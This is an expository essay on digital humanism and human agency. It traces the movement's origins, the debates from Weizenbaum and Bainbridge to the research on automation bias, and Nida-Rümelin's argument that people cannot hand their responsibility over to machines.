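# Human agency and the transfer of decisions to machines in digital humanism

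## What digital humanism is and what it means by human agency

Digital humanism is a movement and body of thought based on the view that people should shape digital technology by human values and stay responsible for its use. Its members include computer scientists, philosophers, lawyers and social scientists, and Vienna has been its centre since 2019. Prem (2024), in *Principles of digital humanism*, lists topics that range from the automation of work and privacy to platform monopolies, state sovereignty and geopolitics, and argues that they belong together because each affects the others. Most of these topics raise the question of how much a person still decides, and is still responsible for, when a machine makes part of the decision.

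### Origins of the term and the movement

The term "digital humanism" first appeared in French. In *Pour un humanisme numérique* (2011), the historian Milad Doueihi described digital humanism as the result of a convergence between an inherited culture and a technology that had become an unprecedented place of social life. He insisted that he was not being nostalgic. He argued that digital technology was already a culture, and even a civilisation, because it had changed how people look at objects, relationships and values.

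Doueihi was describing a condition and proposed no programme. Vitali Rosati (2011), in *Une philosophie du numérique*, a review of Doueihi's book, writes that Doueihi did not want to govern new technology by the values of an older humanism. Doueihi placed digital humanism fourth in a series drawn up by the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, after the aristocratic humanism of the Renaissance, the bourgeois humanism that came with the discovery of the East, and the democratic humanism of the twentieth century. Vitali Rosati also saw a difficulty in this view. If digital culture supplies the categories people use to think about it, they may have to accept its changes without being able to steer them.

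German-language digital humanism starts from the conviction that people can steer digital change. Julian Nida-Rümelin, a philosopher and former German state minister for culture, and Nathalie Weidenfeld, a film theorist, published *Digitaler Humanismus* in 2018, which won Austria's Bruno Kreisky prize for the best political book of that year. In the preface to the English edition, *Digital Humanism* (Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld 2022), they describe two existing strategies of digital change, a market-driven one led by the United States and a state-driven one led by China, and look for a third. They call their position friendly to both technology and people. They oppose what they call "Silicon Valley ideology", a label they admit simplifies, which is the hope that software engineers can build a transparent, error-free world. They argue against it, among other things, that people cannot pass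 their responsibility on to machines.

There is a small dispute about who originated the term. In *Digital Humanism*, a 2023 interview with the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt), Nida-Rümelin calls himself "the originator of the term". Prem traces it to Doueihi and also notes a 2017 exhibition on "a new digital humanism" at Vienna's Museum of Applied Arts. Judging by publication dates, Doueihi was first. But Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld report that Nida-Rümelin had used the phrase in talks for many years before the book. The meaning he gave it, an ethic for directing technology, is also much closer to the current one than Doueihi's is.

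The Viennese initiative began separately. According to *Digital Humanism*, an introductory lecture by Woltran, Werthner and Metakides (2025), it grew out of the international advisory board for informatics at TU Wien, the city's technical university. In spring 2019, about 100 people from fields as different as mathematics, anthropology and law met there for a workshop. The workshop produced TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019), which is dated May of that year and has since been signed by more than 1,000 people. The manifesto opens with a remark by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, that "the system is failing", then turns to monopolies, online extremism, filter bubbles, lost privacy and surveillance. One of its eleven principles reserves for people any decisions that may affect human rights. Its roughly thirty authors include the computer scientists Hannes Werthner,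 Edward Lee and Moshe Vardi. Nida-Rümelin is not among them, though he has since worked closely with the Vienna group.

Politicians took up the phrase quickly. Prem notes that it appeared in the Austrian coalition agreement of 2020, and in June 2021 the foreign ministers of Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovakia signed a declaration on digital humanism in Poysdorf. The Vienna Science and Technology Fund opened its first call for research on it the same year. Companies have also shown interest, but Prem observes that they tend to reinterpret the idea as convenient interfaces and inclusive design, and find it harder to accept the demand for limits on their own power.

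At the start of 2024, Prem did not think digital humanism was yet an academic discipline, because it lacked its own method, body of knowledge, curricula and institutes, and had few technical alternatives to offer. He wrote as a participant, which gives his criticism some weight. Part of that gap has since closed. An open-access textbook, *Introduction to Digital Humanism*, to which Nida-Rümelin contributed, appeared at about the same time as Prem's article. By September 2025, Woltran and colleagues counted about 80 public online lectures, a UNESCO chair at TU Wien, four summer schools in Vienna and one in Rwanda. They had also sent the European Parliament an open letter defending the EU's digital rules. The first research conference took place in Vienna on 20 and 21 November 2025. Its proceedings, *Digital Humanism* (edited by Hagedorn, Schmid and Woltran, 2025), contain 30 full and 12 short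 papers chosen from 98 submissions. Digital humanism now has a textbook and refereed proceedings, as disciplines do, but it is less clear whether it will develop a shared method.

### Five principles

Because the movement has no agreed definition of itself beyond a sentence or two, Prem's summary of its core claims is a useful map. He proposes five principles:

1. Digital technologies change people and their lives, and people and technology evolve together.
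2. Digital technology must protect people, including their freedom and self-determination, and the environment.
3. Digital technology should strengthen democracy and society.
4. People can shape the use of digital technology, because its course is not fate.
5. Machines are not people, and technology should not blur the difference.

Of these, the demand that technology protect human self-determination and the claim that machines are not people bear most directly on agency. For Prem, people's freedom and self-determination should be measures of the development and use of technology, and a good system helps people make their own decisions. A fast, accurate and popular system could therefore still fail by this standard if its users ended up deciding less for themselves than they wished to.

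The claim about machines explains why handing a task to software differs from handing it to a colleague. A travel agent who books the wrong flight can give her reasons, apologise and take the blame. Booking software can do none of this in earnest, so the blame must go to a person, whether the customer, the seller or the programmer. If machines were persons, transferring decisions to them would only move agency from one holder to another, which would be much less worrying.

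It is also the easier of the two to dispute. Humanists have looked for what is special about people in reason, language, creativity and consciousness, and machines now at least imitate some of these. Prem concedes a paradox. Computing rests on the idea that numbers and rules can model practically everything, including living beings, which suggests that people and machines are the same kind of thing. Yet digital humanists want to keep a special place for people and have not yet drawn the boundary clearly. He leans towards a humanism built on *humanitas*, the Latin word for kindness or humaneness, in which what matters is how people care for one another and how technology affects that care. Advances in computing are less likely to undermine this boundary than one based on a list of abilities, but it leaves open what exactly a machine lacks.

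Prem is also aware of the long-standing criticisms that humanism takes the educated European man as its model of the human being and neglects animals and the natural world. The wording of his principles partly addresses these criticisms, since it includes the environment and society as well as the individual.

Transhumanists regard the human body and mind as deficient and want to improve them with implants, bioengineering or other technology. Some versions of transhumanism aim for immortality. Digital humanists want to improve the technology instead, so that it supports people as they are and as they can become by human means.

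### Human agency and its limits

Human agency is a person's capacity to decide and act for their own reasons and to answer for the result. In the abstract of his keynote to the Vienna conference, listed in *DIGHUM-RES25* (2025), Nida-Rümelin calls this capacity the core of humanism in general and describes digital humanism as its application to digital change. He usually speaks of human authorship, meaning that people author their own lives and are free and therefore responsible.

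The definition has two parts, and a person can meet one without the other. A clerk who signs a form she has had no time to read is responsible for the result but had no reasons for it. Someone who picks a film from a recommended list has reasons for the choice but did not decide which films to consider. A machine can weaken either part without affecting the other, so asking whether a human was involved is rarely enough.

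A person can be influenced and still have agency. Helga Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council who co-wrote the Manifesto, points out that a person's autonomy is always relative, because legal norms, values and cultural habits shape and constrain it. A driver who stops at a red light is still an agent, and so is a cook who follows her grandmother's recipe. A machine's influence on a decision therefore does not by itself show a loss of agency. One has to compare the new constraint with the old ones. People can read a law, argue about it and vote to change it, at least in a democracy. But the choices that programmers build into software often stay out of sight, as the signatories of TU Wien's Manifesto complain, and this makes them hard to contest.

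### Delegation, dependence and loss of control

People use "relying on technology" to describe three different conditions, which route planning by phone can illustrate. A woman who knows her city well asks her phone for the quickest way to the station, tells it to avoid the motorway, and follows its directions except when she sees that a street is closed. This is delegation, because she has given a task to a machine while keeping the right to set its limits and take it back. Her agency is intact and may even have grown, because she can spend her attention on the traffic or on the conversation in the car.

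Her son learned to drive with his phone giving directions and has never learned the city's layout. When the battery dies, he cannot find the station, and when the phone suggests an odd detour, he cannot tell whether it avoids a traffic jam or is a mistake. This is dependence, which means being unable to do or judge a task adequately without the machine, whether one has lost the skill or never acquired it. He has the same right as his mother to overrule the phone, but he doesn't know enough to use that right well.

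A courier may know every street in the city, but her employer fixes her route by app and docks her pay when she leaves it. She does not depend on the app, since she could plan a better route without it, but she has no authority over the task. This is loss of control. More skill would not help her because she needs a change in the terms of her work. Control seldom passes to a machine alone, and here the employer holds it and exercises it through the app. Prem counts this kind of shift in control from persons to companies among the movement's main political concerns.

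People who delegate a task can become dependent without choosing to, because they stop practising it. Dependence makes loss of control easier to accept, since people who cannot judge a route have little basis for objecting to it. But neither step is inevitable. Most people have delegated long division to calculators for decades and can still notice when a restaurant bill is clearly wrong.

### What people hand over

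How much is at stake depends on what people hand over to the machine. A holiday by car can illustrate five distinct things they might hand over.

A calculation is the simplest task to hand to a machine. For example, a phone works out the shortest route between two points, and anyone with a map and enough time could check the answer. The traveller has already chosen the destination and chosen to judge routes by distance, so she leaves nothing to the phone that she would call a decision.

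When a machine assesses a person, its output is a judgement about them. An insurer's software scores the traveller as a driver from records of her braking and speed, and a bank's software scores her as a borrower before she can pay for the trip. The insurer or the bank hands over the task, but the traveller bears the consequences and may never have agreed to the arrangement. "Keeping the right to take it back" does little to help her, because she never had that right.

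Websites also select the options she sees. When she searches for a hotel, the website shows her ten out of several hundred. She makes the final choice herself and may be pleased with it, but she never sees the other hotels. Recommendation systems commonly measure how similar a user's past behaviour is to that of other users, or how similar one item is to another, and then show the closest matches. Woltran and colleagues overstate the case when they call individual freedom on the Web a fiction for this reason, since people can and do search for things that nobody recommended to them. Still, whoever writes the similarity measure influences the outcome.

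When the traveller asks a chatbot where she should go and why, she hands some of her thinking to the machine. She can use its reasons as she would a friend's advice, by weighing them against what she wants from a holiday. But if she adopts them without examining them, she no longer forms the judgement herself, and she gives up the part of agency that consists in having her own reasons.

A person can also delegate an action to a machine. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through several steps and can use tools such as a browser or a payment service. If the traveller tells an agent to arrange the trip, it books the hotel and pays for it. The traveller could reject bad advice before it had any effect, but here she may not get that chance, because the agent has already paid by the time she looks.

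The same task can involve either decision support or an automated decision, depending on how people use the machine's output. A credit score is decision support when a loan officer treats it as one piece of information, talks to the applicant and sometimes lends despite a low score. It produces an automated decision when the bank's software rejects every applicant below a certain number, because no person then has real influence on the outcome. Klaus Staudacher, Nida-Rümelin's colleague at the Bavarian institute, would object to the phrase "automated decision". In the bidt interview he maintains that machines decide nothing, and that people made the decision earlier, when they programmed or trained the system. His objection concerns who is responsible, and one can accept it and still need a name for cases in which nobody considers the applicant individually. An officer who has the power to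 depart from the score but never does falls between decision support and automated decision. The bank is formally using decision support, but in practice its applicants receive automated decisions.

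## Judgement, calculation and automation before digital humanism, 1966–2017

Loan officers who can depart from a score but never do are an example of a problem much older than digital humanism. Digital humanism inherited two questions from earlier debates. From the 1960s on, critics inside computer science asked which tasks people should keep even if a computer could do them, while psychologists and engineers asked what happens to the people who stay on to monitor an automatic system.

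### ELIZA and its users

Joseph Weizenbaum, a German-American computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. It was the first language program explicitly designed to interact with people, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot*. Weizenbaum meant it as a tool for studying conversations between people and programs.

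*ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that searched a typed sentence for key words, took the sentence apart by a rule attached to a key word, and assembled a reply by another rule. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program found "you" and "me", kept the words between them, and returned "What makes you think I hate you?", although it held no information about hatred. Weizenbaum's best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist, because a therapist who hears about a boat trip can say "Tell me about boats" and the patient will assume that the therapist has a reason for asking.

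People still confided in the program. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges. In another version, reproduced on a Seton Hill University page about ELIZA, she was outraged to learn that he could read the logs. These are anecdotes, but they suggest that people will tell personal things to a program even when they know it is one. Her wish for privacy proves little about what she believed, since people also want privacy for their diaries. Later writers used "ELIZA effect" to mean the tendency to credit such a program with understanding.

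The response of some professionals also alarmed Weizenbaum. In 1966 the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues proposed that a computer system of this kind could handle several hundred patients an hour. Weizenbaum wondered what therapists must think of their own work if they believed a set of text rules could do it.

### Weizenbaum's argument and McCarthy's reply

Weizenbaum gave his answer in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), whose subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, names the change he feared. In a review, Buchanan (1976) wrote that the book was about the immorality of giving computers tasks that only humans ought to do.

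In this argument, calculation means applying explicit rules, so that anyone or anything that follows them reaches the same result. Judgement means weighing considerations that no rule ranks. Weizenbaum thought that people learn to judge by living a human life, with a body, a childhood and a need for other people. A computer might become intelligent, but through a different history, and its intelligence would remain alien to human concerns. He therefore concluded that people should not give computers some tasks, even if computers could be made to perform them. His main examples were the work of judges and psychiatrists.

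The University of St Andrews' lecture slides *Computer Power and Human Reason* say that Weizenbaum's target was "the imperialism of instrumental reason", the habit of treating every question as one about means. He was not predicting that artificial intelligence would fail, a point the slides also make. In one of his cases, which the slides retell, scientists replaced the question of whether to do harm with the question of how. They wanted to stop the carpet bombing of Vietnam but did not think a moral objection would be enough, so they suggested the widespread use of landmines instead.

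*A Computer and Its Man*, RAND's review of the book, noted that Weizenbaum also wanted limits on research. He opposed projects that would put a computer in place of human respect, understanding or love, and was wary of projects with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee. These included automatic speech recognition, because he expected it to make mass surveillance of telephone calls cheap.

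John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and directed Stanford's AI laboratory, had once asked Weizenbaum what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. McCarthy's answer was "nothing". Weizenbaum thought the question obscene. In a 1976 review, *An Unreasonable Book*, McCarthy objected that moralising that is both vehement and vague invites authoritarian abuse. In a draft, he also listed as one of the book's main points that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum protested that this was a misreading and said his main point was that no single way of seeing the world, whether the computer metaphor, science, religion or a political dogma, was sufficient to understand it. McCarthy's *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) addressed Weizenbaum's complaints one by one, including one about McCarthy's remark that the book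 owed much to the New Left.

Some of McCarthy's allies were less dismissive of the book. In *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, a note from MIT's AI laboratory, Kuipers (1976) praised McCarthy's review but found "important concerns" behind the book's "harsh and sometimes shrill accusations" against AI researchers.

McCarthy and Weizenbaum disagreed about whether the quality of a decision is all that matters about it. If it is, McCarthy's question settles the matter in principle, and a court has no reason to keep its judges once a program passes sentences as good as theirs. In Weizenbaum's view, the court would still lack a judge who understands, from having a life of her own, what it means to lose years of it. McCarthy's complaint about vagueness has some force, though, because Weizenbaum gave examples of tasks that call for judgement but no test for recognising others, and many tasks,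 such as lending, mix judgement with calculation.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Engineers automated what they could in chemical plants, power stations and cockpits, and kept people on to supervise. The National Research Council reported in *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) that fifteen years of automation in the United States had produced more and more jobs that combined great responsibility with very little to do.

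In the same year, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained why such jobs go wrong. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) defined an irony as an outcome directly opposite to what people expected. Designers automate a process because they regard its human operators as unreliable, yet the more advanced the system becomes, the more may depend on the operator.

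She begins by arguing that designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator the tasks they could not think how to automate. The operator therefore has an arbitrary collection of tasks, and must also watch the automatic system and take over if it fails.

Physical skills decay without use, so an operator who has only monitored an automated plant for a long time may have become a beginner again. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new level of output with a few smooth actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. The operator's knowledge of the process fades as well, because people acquire and keep such knowledge by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. Studies of AI at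 work since 2023 have raised this concern again.

When the operator then has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so routine actions are not enough and she needs to be more skilled and less burdened than average. She is also out of touch with the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator taking over in an emergency has no time to do this.

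Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments that found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Automatic alarms can replace human monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

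A company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, and then asks a person to check its decisions. She cannot follow them in real time, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement was inadequate for the task, she has little basis for that judgement. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". An official who reviews a score built from more factors than she can weigh is in much the same position, as later tests of human review showed in more detail.

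Bainbridge did not oppose automation. She cited studies in which pilots in a complex cockpit simulator did better with an autopilot, and in which pilots planned more in an emergency when an autopilot was flying. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators, although nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Where people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, she argued, the computer should use methods and a pace that they can follow, even if this makes it less efficient. She wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that happen too fast for people to handle. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process.

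Bainbridge's remedies require spending where automation seems to have saved money. Systems that rarely need a person may require the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She based her argument on other people's studies and industrial experience, and reported no experiment of her own.

### Levels of automation

Many arrangements are possible between full manual control and full automation. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) examined them for undersea vehicles with arms and sensors that a person operates remotely. They did not think that engineers could yet build robots for one-off undersea tasks, and favoured modest computer help that left at least the higher-level planning to people.

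Their scale has ten levels. In its widely used later wording, the computer gives no help at level 1, offers all the options at level 2, narrows them to a few at level 3 and recommends one at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person objects within a set time. From level 7 upwards it acts without asking. It always informs the person afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its program calls for it at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person.

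Four of these levels, applied to one application for a loan, look like this:

| Level | What the bank's software does | What the loan officer does |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Lists every outcome open to the bank, from the full loan to a refusal | Weighs the applicant's case, chooses an outcome and carries it out |
| 5 | Recommends a refusal and prepares the letter | Must approve the refusal before the letter goes out |
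| 6 | Recommends a refusal and sends the letter at five o'clock | Can stop the letter until five o'clock |
| 10 | Refuses the loan and sends the letter | Has no part in the decision |

The step from level 5 to level 6 reverses the effect of the officer doing nothing. If the officer is ill or has eighty other files to read, an applicant waits for an answer at level 5 but receives a refusal that nobody has considered at level 6. Level 3, which the table leaves out, carries a less visible risk. If the software shows only "full loan" and "refusal", the officer may never think of offering a smaller sum.

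Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, added that a single number is too coarse. They divided a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, and allowed each stage its own level of automation. A bank could let software collect all the records and compute a score, but still have an officer make the decision. Starting from the premise that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it, they proposed choosing the levels by looking first at the effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and then at the machine's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

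Researchers have since disputed how well such models predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with an earlier critic that these models may not describe how operators act in complex systems. The scale also records only who takes which step. If an officer at level 5 approves every recommendation, her applicants get the same outcomes as they would at level 10.

### The discovery of automation bias

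In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, an experiment measuring how readily people behave like that officer. They used "automation bias" to cover two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine has not reported it. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

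*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which eighty students flew a simple simulator, half with a computer aid and half without. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events over eight flights of a little more than eight minutes each. The aid announced events and recommended a response. Both groups knew that the gauges were always right, and the experimenters warned the aided group that the aid could be wrong.

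The aid gave no prompt on six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, or about 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. Both groups could see the same gauges, so the aided students were watching them less closely.

On six other occasions the aid recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. On average, the students followed 3.92 of these six recommendations, or about 65%. Nearly a quarter of the students followed all six, and only one followed none. There is no comparable figure for the unaided group because it received no recommendations.

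The aided students put the machine's reliability at about 81% when it was 94%, so blind faith in it does not explain these errors well. Those who agreed more strongly that it let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds, though this is a correlation among 39 people whom the experimenters questioned afterwards. In an interview for Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), Skitka also mentioned the wish to save effort and the tendency to treat computers as authorities.

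The aid still improved performance overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. An employer who looked only at the total would have good reason to buy the aid, but would not know that users had missed about half of the aid's mistakes.

Experiments in which students press buttons for course credit are weak evidence of how professionals behave, but pilots made similar errors. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots of five other signs of a fire. Virtually all of them still shut down the engine, though they later said in a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

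In a follow-up experiment with 144 students, Skitka found no significant reduction in errors from adding a second crew member, showing an on-screen reminder to verify, or telling participants that they must verify. Explaining automation bias to participants in advance lowered the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce the number of unannounced events they missed. The result for the second crew member is discouraging for any organisation that hopes to make a system safe by adding another reviewer.

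Alberdi et al. (2009) objected to calling such errors "over-reliance" because the word encourages managers to retrain the user, when several mechanisms may be at work and training does not address them all. Their case study concerned alerting systems in health care, where a user can miss a problem because the machine has not flagged it. The objection does not change the measured error rates, but it shifts some attention from the user's character to the design of the task.

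### Settled and open questions by 2017

By 2017 there was strong evidence that people monitor reliable machines poorly, and better machines had not removed the problem. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a 2012 review of three fields in which technology plays a critical role, found that speed and reliability had improved but Bainbridge's ironies persisted. It also found new ironies. Cloud computing, for example, had become so cheap that developers could bypass their company's procedures, which sometimes made the resulting systems less dependable.

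The experiments could not settle the dispute over which decisions should stay human. They measured how often people miss a silent alarm, not whether a bank owes an applicant the judgement of another person. Their results also fit opposite policies. If people check machines badly, a bank might drop the token reviewer and let the software decide, or it might return the whole decision to its officers so that they stay in practice. Parasuraman and his co-authors would have the bank choose by the effects on performance and the consequences of mistakes. Weizenbaum held that good performance alone could not justify handing over a task that called for human judgement.

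## The 2018 argument that responsibility cannot be delegated

Weizenbaum wanted people to keep the tasks that call for judgement but gave no test for recognising them. In *Digitaler Humanismus*, Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld tried to say what judging consists of. A person who judges weighs reasons, and in their view this weighing also makes her responsible for what she does. The book spreads the argument over some twenty short chapters, many of which open with a scene from a science-fiction film. Put together, it has five steps:

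1. People act for reasons. They can consider what speaks for and against an action, and do what they judge best.
2. Reasons conflict, and no master rule fixes how much each one counts.
3. Someone therefore has to weigh them, and whoever does so is the author of the act and responsible for it.
4. Computers can simulate this weighing but do not do it.
5. So a computer is the author of nothing, and responsibility for what it does stays with people.

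The third step contains the idea of human authorship. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld argue that a person is the author of her life only if she chooses both her goals and the means to them, and only if the result of her deliberation is open when she begins. An opportunist who adjusts her wishes to whatever meets the least resistance loses this authorship, even though nobody forces her. Klaus Staudacher, in *Digital humanism – what it is and what it entails*, adds that responsible people can question goals that others have set for them.

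In support of the second step, the book argues that the two best-known candidates for a master rule are too simple for real moral life. Utilitarians tell people to maximise total welfare, and Kant told them to act only on principles they could want everyone to follow. But a request is also a reason to help, a promise is a reason to keep it, and a role brings its own duties. A teacher whose school is on fire has a duty to her class and another to her own child in the next room. In the bidt interview, Nida-Rümelin says there is no "ethical meta-principle" for weighing these reasons and duties, but he borrows a guide from law, which is to resolve a conflict so that as few values and norms as possible have to give way.

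### A doctor's decision

Suppose an 84-year-old woman with heart failure is in hospital and wants to go home. Software trained on the records of earlier patients predicts that she will live eight months on average if she stays and five if she leaves. To turn these numbers into a recommendation, someone has to decide how much a month at home is worth compared with a month on the ward. If that ratio is *w*, going home is the better choice when 5*w* > 8, or *w* > 1.6. The records are the basis for the two predictions and may also show what other patients chose, but they don't determine what *w* should be for her.

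Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld describe optimisation software in the same way. The engineer can adjust the probabilities and the values, and the program then calculates which option has the highest expected value.

The patient could supply *w* herself, but her doctor would still have more to consider. He has promised that she will be home for her birthday, but her daughter, who would have to nurse her, is already exhausted. The patient may mainly want to get away from a noisy room. The doctor may find a plan that sacrifices less, such as four more days of treatment followed by a nurse's visits at home, which would fit Nida-Rümelin's guide. If the patient is capable of deciding, she may refuse treatment whatever he thinks, which makes her the author of the decision to leave and him the author of his advice.

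A chatbot could list the same considerations as the doctor and recommend the same four days, perhaps more clearly. According to the fourth step, it would have weighed nothing. This does not follow from the second step. Even if no rule governs the weighing, a system trained on thousands of doctors' decisions might reproduce their pattern without anyone having written a rule down. The book's answer is that self-learning systems still run on algorithms and that people choose the results they should aim for. That is true of how the machines work, but it does not settle whether they weigh anything, so the fourth step needs separate support.

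### Searle on understanding and syntax

The argument's first support is a thought experiment that the American philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room. People outside pass her a story in Chinese and questions about it. She identifies the characters by their shapes, looks them up in a rulebook written in English, and passes back the characters it prescribes. Her answers are so good that a Chinese speaker outside believes someone in the room understands the language, but she does not understand a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program likewise processes symbols without understanding them.

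Searle's target was "strong AI", the view that running the right program is thinking. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld also reject "weak AI", which they define as the claim that computers could in principle simulate all human thought and decision. Searle used "weak AI" for a more modest claim, which he accepted, that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. His thought experiment cannot refute their stronger claim, because it assumes a flawless imitation of a Chinese speaker. At most, it shows that a perfect simulation would still lack understanding.

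Searle discussed several objections in the same paper. According to the systems reply, the person is only one part of the room, and the whole system may understand Chinese, just as a brain understands things that no single neuron does. Searle answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. She would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. Critics objected that the memorised program might produce an understanding she had no access to. Others proposed putting the program into a robot, so that cameras and limbs would connect its symbol for "hamburger" to real hamburgers. Searle replied that the cameras would only send more symbols into the room.

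A third objection is that people judge from behaviour that others understand, and should judge the Chinese room the same way. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld think that other people and the higher mammals resemble us closely enough for us to recognise their mental states, while computers do not. Resemblance is reasonable evidence of a mind, but a lack of resemblance is weaker evidence against one. Philosophers still disagree about the room, and it would be unwise to rest a theory of responsibility on it alone.

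In 1990 Searle went further and argued that computers process symbols only in the sense that their users interpret them that way. A physicist who examines a computer finds voltages, and people decide that one range counts as 1 and another as 0. The syntax (the symbols and the rules for combining them) therefore depends on an observer. In *Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI*, an essay on the book's central argument, Nida-Rümelin calls this reasoning "radical, simple, and accurate".

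The usual reply, which David Chalmers developed in detail in the 1990s, is that an observer cannot read any program into any object. To run a program, a device must have parts that would have changed as the program requires if the input had been different. A laptop meets this condition and a brick wall does not, regardless of the observer. Users still decide whether a number in the laptop stands for a temperature or a price, so the question about meaning remains. The argument also creates a problem for its own supporters, because Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld write that intentions and reasons cannot be objects of physics. If a thing's absence from physics proved that computers lacked it, the same argument would prove that a doctor's brain contained no reasons.

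### Gödel's theorem

To refute weak AI, the authors need something that people can do and computers cannot even simulate. They look for it in Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, and their afterword calls the results of Gödel and other logicians a "conclusive refutation".

Take a set of axioms and rules, *F*, that a computer could apply and that includes basic arithmetic. Assume that *F* is consistent, so that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence *G* about numbers that is true exactly when *F* contains no proof of it:

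*G* ↔ "*F* does not prove *G*"

If *F* is consistent, it cannot prove *G*, so *G* is true. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher John Lucas concluded that the mind is not a machine, because a person can see that *G* is true while the machine cannot prove it. The physicist Roger Penrose later built a theory of consciousness on a similar argument. Nida-Rümelin sides with Lucas but is agnostic about Penrose's claims on consciousness.

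Hilary Putnam had already answered an earlier version of this argument in 1960. A person can see only that *G* is true if *F* is consistent, and *F* can prove that too. To conclude that *G* is true, she would have to know that *F* is consistent, and nobody could expect to establish this for a program complicated enough to reproduce a mathematician's thinking. Alan Turing pointed out in 1950 that logicians had proved that every particular machine has limits, but nobody had proved that people have none. Gödel himself concluded only that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that no human mind can ever solve.

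The appeal to Gödel also relies on too high a standard for a simulation. A program that imitates a mathematician has to prove what mathematicians prove and make some of their mistakes, but it need not prove every truth of arithmetic, since mathematicians don't do that either.

*Digital Humanism and the Limits of AI* also contains a technical error. Nida-Rümelin writes that the calculi of first-order predicate logic, the logic of "all" and "some", "do not allow for algorithmic proof writing", and gives the incompleteness theorem as the fundamental reason. But a computer that works through all possible proofs in order will eventually find one for every valid formula of this logic. Alonzo Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide for every formula whether it is valid, so a search for a proof that doesn't exist may run forever. Students of logic need ingenuity because blind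 search is far too slow, not because it would miss proofs that they could find.

### Innovation and prediction

Nida-Rümelin takes another argument from the philosopher Karl Popper. If people worked like deterministic machines, someone could in principle predict everything they would come to know. But anyone who predicted a discovery in full would already have made it, so it would no longer be new. He concludes that, since real innovation happens, people do not work like machines.

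The argument is weakest where it infers that somebody knows an outcome beforehand because rules determine it. The trillionth digit of π was always determined, but nobody knew it until a computer calculated it. Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld discuss AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game, it played a move that professional commentators first took for a mistake and later admired. The programmers had written the learning procedure without knowing that it would lead to this move. Nida-Rümelin could reply that such a move is not *genuine* innovation because a machine produced it, but that would assume what he wants to prove.

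Nida-Rümelin cautiously concludes that it is more plausible that weak AI is false than that there is no genuine innovation. If computation and innovation are compatible, however, there is no need to reject either weak AI or genuine innovation.

### Mathematical results from 2026

Mathematics is a fair test of the claim about human reasoning because the authors chose it and experts can check a proof without first deciding whether its producer understood it. Two cases from early 2026 differ in how outsiders could check them.

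In January, OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 and Aristotle, Harmonic's theorem-proving system, produced a proof for number 728 on a public list of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Aristotle wrote the proof in Lean, a formal language in which a small program checks every step. The mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously. Lean can confirm only that such a proof establishes the formal statement. Erdős's wording was imprecise, so people had to decide whether the formal statement expressed what he meant.

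In February, eleven mathematicians published *First Proof*, ten questions from their own research whose answers they had not yet released. OpenAI at first thought six of its model's answers were probably correct, but accepted that one was wrong after outside mathematicians examined them. A company's own assessment is weaker evidence than a proof that others have checked.

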